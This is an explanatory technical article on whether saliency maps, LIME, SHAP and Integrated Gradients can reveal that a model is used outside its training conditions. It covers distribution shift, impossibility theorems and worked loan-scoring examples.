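# Can feature-attribution explanations show that an AI model is being used outside the conditions it was built for?

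## What do saliency maps, LIME and SHAP show, and what is deployment-context mismatch?

A feature attribution explains one output of an AI model by scoring how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a line on a loan application, contributed to that output. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are the best-known ways of computing these scores, and some lending software already displays scores of this kind next to its recommendations. These methods were originally meant to help people understand models too complex to read directly, not to warn users that a model is working under conditions its builders did not plan for.

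In *Seamful XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) describe a bank customer, Ahmed, whose loan application is rejected by a decision-support program. Nadia, a senior loan officer, knows that Ahmed is one of the bank's best customers, so she checks the program's feature-level explanation. Nothing in it seems wrong. But the developers last updated the program in 2020, when applicants could hold only three active loans. New regulations raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. The program rejected him for exceeding the old limit, and if Nadia had known this, she could have asked for a manual review.

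The case is a hypothetical scenario that Ehsan and colleagues wrote with loan officers who had used automated lending software. They took the features in the explanation from systems those officers work with. They call the gap between the old limit and the new one a seam, which they define as a mismatch between what an AI system's designers and developers assumed and the reality of the setting where people use it. Deployment-context mismatch is a plainer name for much the same thing, and it includes rules and practices that are not in the data.

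An attribution for Ahmed's application might well give "four active loans" a large negative score. The score would be correct, because the loans did cause the rejection. Whether Nadia could also have learned from it that something was wrong depends on what goes into the calculation.

### How the methods compute their scores

Take a model f that turns an input x, with d features, into a single number f(x). For an image classifier, this number could be the score for the class "dog".

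**Gradient saliency** measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the method by analogy with a linear model. If the class score were S(I) = w·I + b, where I lists the pixel values of the image, then the size of each weight in w would indicate how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

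w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

One backward pass through the network yields all of these derivatives. A colour image has three of them per pixel, one for each colour channel c, and the saliency map M keeps the largest in absolute value for the pixel in row i and column j:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

Drawn as a heat map, the bright pixels are the ones that need the smallest change to move the score the most.

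The weakness of this method is that it measures the model's sensitivity only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

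**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

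IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the feature's score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

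The drawback is that somebody has to choose the baseline, and the scores depend on that choice. With a black baseline, the formula always gives a black pixel a score of zero, whatever the model does with it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). Measured from the baseline (0, 0), the two features get ½ each. Measured from (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The model and its output are the same in both calculations, and each answer is correct for its baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heat map should state them.

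**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients or access to the inside of the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work on any classifier that can be given inputs and that returns readable outputs. For a photograph, it works as follows.

1. Perturbing. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many variants of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. A string of ones and zeros, z′, lists which patches are still present in a given variant z.
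2. Querying. It runs the model on every variant and records the output f(z).
3. Weighting by distance. Variants that resemble the original count for more. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fitting. It looks for a linear model g(z′) = w·z′ that makes the weighted error, the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all variants, as small as it can while using only a few patches.

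The weights w of this simple stand-in model are the explanation. A large positive weight means that, for pictures close to this one, the presence of the patch pushed the output towards the class being explained. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network because LIME has to query the model so many times.

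LIME works differently on tables of numbers, such as loan applications. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software, which splits each feature's range into four bins with roughly equal shares of the training data. To make a variant of the input, the software picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve, cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and variance of the training cases in that bin. The stand-in model receives only whether each of the variant's values falls in the same bin as the original, not the value itself, so explanations read like "income between A and B raised the score". Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation depends only on which bins the input's values fall into. Two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one applicant's values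 are at the far edge of each bin.

**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the output that one would expect from the model if one knew only the features in the set S. With no features known, this is the base value, the model's average output over some reference data. Now reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change that it brings about. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature i this gives the Shapley value:

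φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the features in S, and w(S) is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example f = x₁ × x₂, measured from (0, 0), revealing x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and then revealing x₂ raises it to 1, so x₂ is credited with the whole increase. In the reverse order, x₁ is credited with it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

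As with Integrated Gradients, the scores obey a fixed sum:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − base value

So the scores in a SHAP chart add up to the full difference between the average output and the output for this case. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy this rule and two others. A missing feature must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ), the feature's weight times its difference from its average.

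The exact calculation requires a value for every subset of features, which for 20 features means about a million, so practical versions approximate it. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does but with weights that recover the Shapley values. Most models cannot accept missing values, so the program has to fill in the features left out of each subset. It can draw them from the reference data without regard to the features in the subset, which may produce cases that do not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of employment. Or it can draw values that fit the features in the subset. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two procedures agree only when the features are independent of one another, which they seldom are in real data.

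Two established methods can divide the credit differently even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

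All these calculations use the model, the case at hand and, except in plain gradient saliency, some artificial or reference cases for comparison. They do not use the lending rules now in force.

### Kinds of mismatch

A model's training distribution is the population of cases its training data came from, including how often each kind of case occurs. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the model is used on cases that differ from that population. The term covers several situations, but not all of Ahmed's problem.

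Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not change.

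An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike those in the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. Covariate shift is a property of a population, and it can occur even when every case looks ordinary on its own, if the proportions of cases have changed. This difference affects what a user can check. As *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes, an analyst with many new cases can compare their distribution with the old one. With only one new case, the analyst must choose between anomaly detection, which measures how far that case lies from the original data, and a model whose output expresses its own uncertainty.

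The patients a model is used on can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. These figures are good evidence that the model was being used on different patients, but weak evidence about how often it was wrong, because they count alerts rather than errors.

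Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of models of hospital census (the number of patients in hospital) during the pandemic. People with mild illness stayed away and admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients, so patterns from earlier years no longer held. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses the term differently, only for the appearance of new classes after training. Under that definition, the Chinese traffic sign might count as a concept shift.

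In Ahmed's case, the rule changed, but no feature records the change. This is a form of concept shift, because the same application now deserves a different answer. Nothing in the application is new, since applicants with four active loans could also have applied in 2020, when rejecting them was correct. A monitor that tracks the inputs may therefore miss the change. A monitor that compares the model's outputs with correct decisions would detect it only after enough decisions had accumulated under the new rule, whereas a person who had read the new regulation would know on the first day.

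Unrecorded practices can cause the same harm as unrecorded rules. One participant in Ehsan and colleagues' design study imagined cancer specialists in South Asia using a treatment-planning model whose data came from North America. Another added that South Asian clinics normally give higher doses per session because of machine failures and power cuts that American hospitals don't have to plan for.

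Some changes in practice do show up in the data. The monitoring system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* detected shifts at one hospital when the number of two common blood tests changed. But it found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of their troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage.

### How a spurious correlation turns a change of setting into errors

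Not every shift does harm. The effect depends largely on what the model has learned to rely on, especially spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no stable link to it elsewhere.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created a spurious correlation. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they then gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, it still told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

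More test photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because in those the background gives the right answer. The errors start when the setting changes, as when a dog appears against an open sky, which the network treats as a cue for "bird". This is a covariate shift, because the mix of backgrounds has changed but the relation between the animal and its label has not. A network that had learned the shapes of the animals might have made few additional errors. The main reason to hope that attributions can help is that a heat map highlighting the bamboo can reveal the reliance on background before anybody photographs a dog against the sky.

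In medicine, the unstable pattern may come from how hospitals treat patients. Garreau and von Luxburg recount the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, probably because hospitals treated them fastest and so more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide who could wait, asthmatic patients would lose the prompt care that had produced the pattern, and the prediction would become false.

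### Accuracy, warning and behaviour

An attribution can "work" in at least three senses: it can describe the model accurately, reveal a mismatch between the model and its setting, or change what people do. An attribution that works in one sense may not work in the others.

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it is accurate about the model. One common test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Another replaces the model's weights with random numbers and checks that the attribution changes, as it should if it depends on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point to. A heat map centred on the dog looks plausible even if the network used the bamboo. Nadia could judge only plausibility, because she saw a list of sensible features and could not test it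 against the model.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have shown her the mismatch, because the program did apply a three-loan limit, and what made this a mistake was a regulation outside the program. To find the mismatch, she needed to compare the explanation with the current rules. The comparison is easier with the birds and dogs, because anyone who looks at the picture knows that bamboo is not part of a dog.

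Even a visible mismatch may not lead people to the right decision. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to say whether they would recommend each model for sale. When a model relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the attribution did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not reject the model as firmly as they rejected models with other defects.

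Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction, which is enough confidence in one output to act on it, from trust in a model, which is confidence that it will behave reasonably once in use. Both are attitudes, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and unwarranted trust means confidence beyond what the model's performance on the cases at hand justifies. A person can rely on an output while doubting it. Nadia may doubt the program and still sign the rejection, because she has no argument against it to show her manager. A questionnaire about trust would record her doubts but not her reliance, which only the signed form would show.

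Sarpong and Commey observe that most evaluations of feature attributions test the scores only against the model, without human participants, and that studies of domain experts doing their actual work remain rare.

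## Could an attribution reveal an unfamiliar input even in principle?

An explanation can reveal something only if its calculation depends on it. The calculation does not use the lending rules. To reveal an unfamiliar input, the calculation would have to depend on how often similar cases occurred in the training data, but the usual attribution methods use those data only in a limited way, if at all.

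### What goes into the calculation

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature attribution very generally, as a function Φ(f, μ, x) that returns one score per feature. Here f is the fitted model, x is the case to explain, and μ is the baseline, which can be a single input or, as is usual for SHAP, a sample of the training data.

If two training histories end in the same f and μ, every x gets the same explanation under both, even if one history contained a thousand cases like x and the other contained none.

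Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy "implementation invariance", which means that two networks with the same output for every input must receive identical attributions, even if they differ internally. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they don't want explanations to depend on those differences. This requirement is sensible for explaining what a model computes, but it also means that the training data can influence an explanation only through the model's outputs and the baseline.

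Completeness is a further obstacle. SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the whole difference between the model's output and the baseline output among the named features, so there is no remainder that could indicate an unfamiliar input. If a model extrapolates badly and returns an absurdly high output, they attribute the excess to income, loans and the other features. LIME's scores need not add up to the whole difference, and the simple model it fits to approximate the real one does leave an error. But that error measures how far the real model departs from a straight line around x, and a model can be linear in a region where it had no training data.

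### A loan model with two features

A constructed example shows what this means for Ahmed. Suppose that the bank's program computes

score = 0.9 − 0.2 × loans + 0.01 × (income − 50)

with income in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. The baseline is an average applicant with 1.5 active loans and an income of 50, who scores 0.6. This program is simpler than the one in the scenario by Ehsan and colleagues, because it subtracts something for every loan instead of enforcing a limit. It still rejects Ahmed, who has 4 loans and, let us say, an income of 80. His score is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.4.

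For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as SHAP, each feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that SHAP gives this result even for correlated features, as long as it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Ahmed's attributions are therefore:

- loans: −0.2 × (4 − 1.5) = −0.5
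- income: 0.01 × (80 − 50) = +0.3

They add up to −0.2, the difference between his 0.4 and the baseline's 0.6.

Now suppose the legal limit rises from three loans to five. The rejection, which was correct under the old limit, may now be a mistake. The limit does not appear in the formula, the baseline or the application, so the attributions are still −0.5 and +0.3 and Nadia sees the same chart.

The chart can instead help someone find out how to change the program's decision. Chen and colleagues tested this use on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them one at a time to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the kind of Shapley values in Ahmed's chart than when they used a version that takes correlations into account. Ahmed could likewise learn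 from his chart that his loans are holding him back. If he paid off one of them, his score would rise to 0.6 and the program would approve him. This is accurate advice about the program, but under the new rule he shouldn't have to follow it. As Ehsan and colleagues describe the gap, a feature-level explanation covers why the system made a decision, but Nadia also needed to know why it could not take the new regulation into account.

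A second applicant, with 3 loans and an income of 55, illustrates the problem of unfamiliar inputs. She scores 0.35, with attributions of −0.3 for loans and +0.05 for income. Two hypothetical banks built their programs from different records, and each bank's records contain four kinds of past applicant in equal numbers.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants (loans, income) | (0, 45), (0, 55), (3, 45), (3, 55) | (0, 55), (1, 55), (2, 45), (3, 45) |
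| Average applicant | 1.5 loans, income 50 | 1.5 loans, income 50 |
| Share of past applicants just like her | one quarter | none |
| Her attributions | −0.3 and +0.05 | −0.3 and +0.05 |

If underwriters at both banks had scored their past applicants by the formula above, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover that formula from either bank's records. Both banks would then have the same model and the same baseline, so they would give her the same explanation.

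At Bank B, three loans and an income of 55 are each ordinary, but they never occurred together, so the bank's program is extrapolating. If three loans were harmless for people on higher incomes, the bank's records could not have shown it. Her attributions are also smaller than Ahmed's, so if anything her case looks more routine than his.

For a nonlinear model, SHAP's scores depend on more than the average of the reference data. Each reference case still affects the scores only through the model's outputs on hybrid inputs, which combine some of that case's values with some from x. SHAP never measures how close x is to the reference data.

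### Where some information about the data gets in

The argument has limits, because the baseline carries some information about the data. An applicant with 12 loans would get −0.2 × (12 − 1.5) = −2.1 for that feature, more than four times Ahmed's score. A loan officer used to scores between −1 and 1 would probably notice.

But the size of an attribution depends on how the model uses the feature as well as on how unusual the value is. If the program ignores age, an age entered as 150 gets an attribution of zero. If the penalty for loans levelled off at five, 12 loans would get the same attribution as five. And when an extreme value does produce a large attribution, the officer could have seen a value like "12 loans" on the application. The attribution does not help the officer spot the combination that was new to Bank B, which is much harder to see by eye.

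More of the data enters when SHAP uses conditional distributions, filling in the missing features only from past applicants who match on the known ones. At Bank B, everyone with three loans had an income of 45, so knowing only her loans gives an expected score of 0.25. Everyone with an income of 55 had no loans or one, so knowing only her income gives 0.85. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley formula requires, gives:

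- loans: ½ × [(0.25 − 0.6) + (0.35 − 0.85)] = −0.425
- income: ½ × [(0.85 − 0.6) + (0.35 − 0.25)] = +0.175

At Bank A, where loans and income are unrelated, the same calculation still gives −0.3 and +0.05. So with conditional distributions, the two training histories do lead to different explanations.

It is still hard to see a warning in the new applicant's scores. By the same method, Bank B's past applicants all have loan scores between −0.225 and +0.225 and income scores of −0.125 or +0.125. The new applicant's scores stand out against these, but a single chart does not include the past applicants' scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares whole distributions of attributions, which is a different technique from reading one explanation.

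A large conditional score can also have causes unrelated to rarity. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it a score because it is correlated with features the model uses.

Rare values can have the same effect. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with three unrelated features that usually lie within a few units of zero, and explains a case where their values are 3, −3 and 10. Hardly any reference case has a third value near 10, so an average over "matching" cases includes little besides the case itself. Revealing the third value therefore seems to determine the output, and that feature gets a higher score than the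 first even if the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), also found that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Rarity therefore affects the score, but a reader can't separate its effect from that of correlation or of the model's real reliance on the feature.

None of this helps with concept shift or unrecorded rules, because the 2021 regulation is not among the applicants' features. The bank could take its baseline from recent applicants instead. If they held 2 loans on average, Ahmed's score for loans would change from −0.5 to −0.4. But the bank would see the same change if it had merely opened a branch in a district where people borrow more.

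### Why a model can stay confident far from its data

Complete attributions divide up the model's output, so they could still reveal an unfamiliar input if the output changed on such inputs. Ideally, a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, would fall.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks, a common type, can make highly confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

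Take any input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that has left one of them cannot come back to it. Because their number is finite, the path must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ contains the weights for class k in that region and aₖ is a constant. The network then converts the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

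confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

As α grows, the class whose score rises fastest pulls further ahead, and its confidence approaches 100%. Suppose the scores of two classes rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of α, and the constants are zero. The leading class then has a confidence of 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and more than 99.99% at α = 50. The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in the same region. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

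The loan formula behaves similarly. If a clerk entered Ahmed's income as 80,000 instead of 80, his score would be 799.6, and the chart would show income as an overwhelming reason to approve him.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They tested the effect on four image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9% and then forcing the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting noise images still received a confidence above 95%.

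Confidence fell on real but unfamiliar pictures, though often not by enough to tell them apart from familiar ones. One network, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

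The problem does not affect every classifier. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to training examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. But the problem may not be limited to ReLU networks. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that results about ReLU networks do not automatically carry over to networks with smoother activation functions. When they tested a network with GELU, a smooth alternative, its error grew without limit on both sides of the training data, although the shape of a single GELU unit suggests that the output should level off on one side.

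There is also evidence that networks often give more cautious outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. As the difference grew, the outputs generally moved closer to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is how often each class occurred in training. They found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They also found exceptions, such as inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

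The two findings are compatible because an input can be far from the data in more than one way. Scaling up an input strengthens the signals inside a network, whereas sketches and rotated or noisy pictures seem to weaken them. Financial data may be closer to the case Hein and colleagues describe, because an income has no fixed maximum.

Even if the output did move towards the training average for unfamiliar inputs, an attribution would be a poor way to detect them. Its scores would add up to almost zero, but so do the scores for many ordinary inputs. For example, an ordinary applicant with 2 loans and an income of 60 gets attributions of −0.1 and +0.1 from the loan formula, so her output is exactly the baseline.

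In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why a classifier's output may not give a warning. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. One that has learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to share some of the features it uses. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which compares the network's internal features with those of the training images, ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from a class the network was trained on only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

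Familiar photographs can also produce low confidence, since many show several objects and could take more than one label. Across 14 image models, a cut-off on confidence or a similar measure that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger models did better, but even the largest, trained on data from across the internet, did not learn features that fully separated the two groups. An attribution for such a model can hardly show a difference that the model does not represent.

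Developers can build a signal for unfamiliar inputs into the model. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. When it is high, the proposed system withholds the attribution and warns the user that the model lacks training for the case. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In both designs, the warning comes from the added component, not from the attribution.

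### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves near a given case. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task, and the theorem does not prove that attributions cannot do it.

Imagine a user who sees the attribution for x and has to choose between two descriptions of the model, for example that a slightly higher income would raise the score or that it would lower it. The user's method has two success rates. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. Someone who flips a coin gets 50% for both, and any other way of guessing without looking at the model also gives two rates that add up to 100%. The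 theorem states that a user who relies on the attribution cannot beat this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and "linear". Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around x, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image or a sample of training data normally meets this condition.
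- The range of possible models is wide enough to include some that behave in either way near x and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

The proof uses the fact that completeness ties the attribution score to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from x. Take a model with income as its only feature, a baseline of 50 and an applicant who earns 80. In one version, the output rises steadily from 0.6 at an income of 50 to 0.9 at 80 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0.6 to 1.0 at an income of 70 and then falls, passing 0.9 at 80. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.3 in both, because the output at 80 is 0.3 higher than at the baseline. But a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such a pair for any two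 behaviours near x and any attribution score.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP charts may still be reliable for the models that developers actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete and so fall outside the theorem, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The proof also does not cover conditional Shapley values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

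The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula, because their attributions reveal the model's behaviour correctly. Anyone who knows the baseline can work out from Ahmed's attributions that each loan lowers the score by 0.2 points and each additional thousand of income raises it by 0.01. Nadia still could not learn about the new limit from them, so the argument from what goes into the calculation does not depend on the theorem.

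*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. If developers retrain a model with a different random seed, the order in which SHAP ranks such features can flip up to half the time. A change in their ranking after a routine update is therefore weak evidence that the data have changed, though the theorem itself is not about distribution shift.

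Bilodeau and colleagues offer a way around their own theorem, which is to run the model many times on slightly altered inputs and observe how the output changes. For example, a user might want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray image. If there is a known bound on how fast the output can change, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that react, with no false alarms. This would not have helped Nadia. Even if she ran the loan formula on every possible application and learned exactly how it behaves, she would still not know whether it came from Bank A's records or Bank B's, or whether the legal limit is now three loans or five.

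## Is the explanation itself still accurate on shifted data?

An attribution that gives no warning about an unfamiliar case could still be useful if it correctly described how the model handled that case. LIME and the common form of SHAP have trouble doing this because they query the model on artificial inputs, made by replacing or deleting features. Many of these inputs resemble the training data less than the case itself does, so the scores depend partly on how the model behaves where it had no training data.

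### Applicants who could not exist

Suppose a bank's reference data contain three past applicants, all of whom started work at 21. A new applicant is 25 and has worked for 4 years. To calculate her age's contribution, SHAP keeps her age and substitutes each past applicant's years of work in turn. To calculate the contribution of her years of work, it keeps those and substitutes each past applicant's age.

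| Age | Years of work | Where the row comes from | Could this person exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | first past applicant, identical to the new one | yes |
| 45 | 24 | second past applicant | yes |
| 65 | 44 | third past applicant | yes |
| 25 | 24 | her age, second applicant's years | no, she would have started work at 1 |
| 25 | 44 | her age, third applicant's years | no, she would have started before her birth |
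| 45 | 4 | second applicant's age, her years | yes, but the bank has no such case |
| 65 | 4 | third applicant's age, her years | yes, but the bank has no such case |

If the bank's program computes its score as age / 100, she scores 0.25 and the average past applicant scores 0.45. SHAP correctly gives −0.20 to age and 0 to years of work. Now add a quirk to the program: whenever the years of work exceed the age, it returns a score of 1. No real application can trigger the quirk, so no test on real applications can reveal it, but SHAP triggers it with the 25-year-old who has worked for 44 years. With only her age known, the expected score rises from 0.25 to (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.50, and the attributions become:

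- age: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.45) + (0.25 − 0.45)] = −0.075
- years of work: ½ × [(0.45 − 0.45) + (0.25 − 0.50)] = −0.125

The chart now shows her years of work as the main reason for her low score, although the program uses only age to score any applicant who could exist. A neural network may well contain a rule like this by accident, because no training case corrects how it scores impossible applicants.

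Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often ordinary SHAP fails to identify the features that make a case an outlier. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features lay close to the same value, either 0 or 1. The remaining 1% were outliers only because their first five features lay close to the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier had to give its five highest scores to those five features. Ordinary SHAP got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data contained little noise and for two thirds when they contained the most. It combines values from different cases, which breaks the agreement between features and creates new outliers. Because the right answer was known, this is good evidence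 that the errors are real. But the detector looks for broken correlations, which makes it an especially hard test for a method that breaks them, and the error rate could be lower for other models.

The same weakness can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, yet SHAP's overall score for sex fell to zero. An auditor who looked only at that score might conclude that the developers had removed the bias.

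### Deleted words and random starting points

For text, the artificial inputs are sentences with words missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a developer who trains BERT, a language model, to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a program replaces the word with a placeholder for missing text and measures how far the output changes. But the training data for this task never included the placeholder, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's state before this training, the training settings and the random numbers that set its initial weights. Every explanation uses that output as its point of comparison, so two models that learned the same thing about words could get different explanations.

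Hase and colleagues accept that the output changed when the word disappeared, and that this is a fact about the model whatever caused it. But they object that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, not the random seed. They base their claim that the seed influences explanations on what researchers already know about neural networks, and their main experiments do not measure this influence separately.

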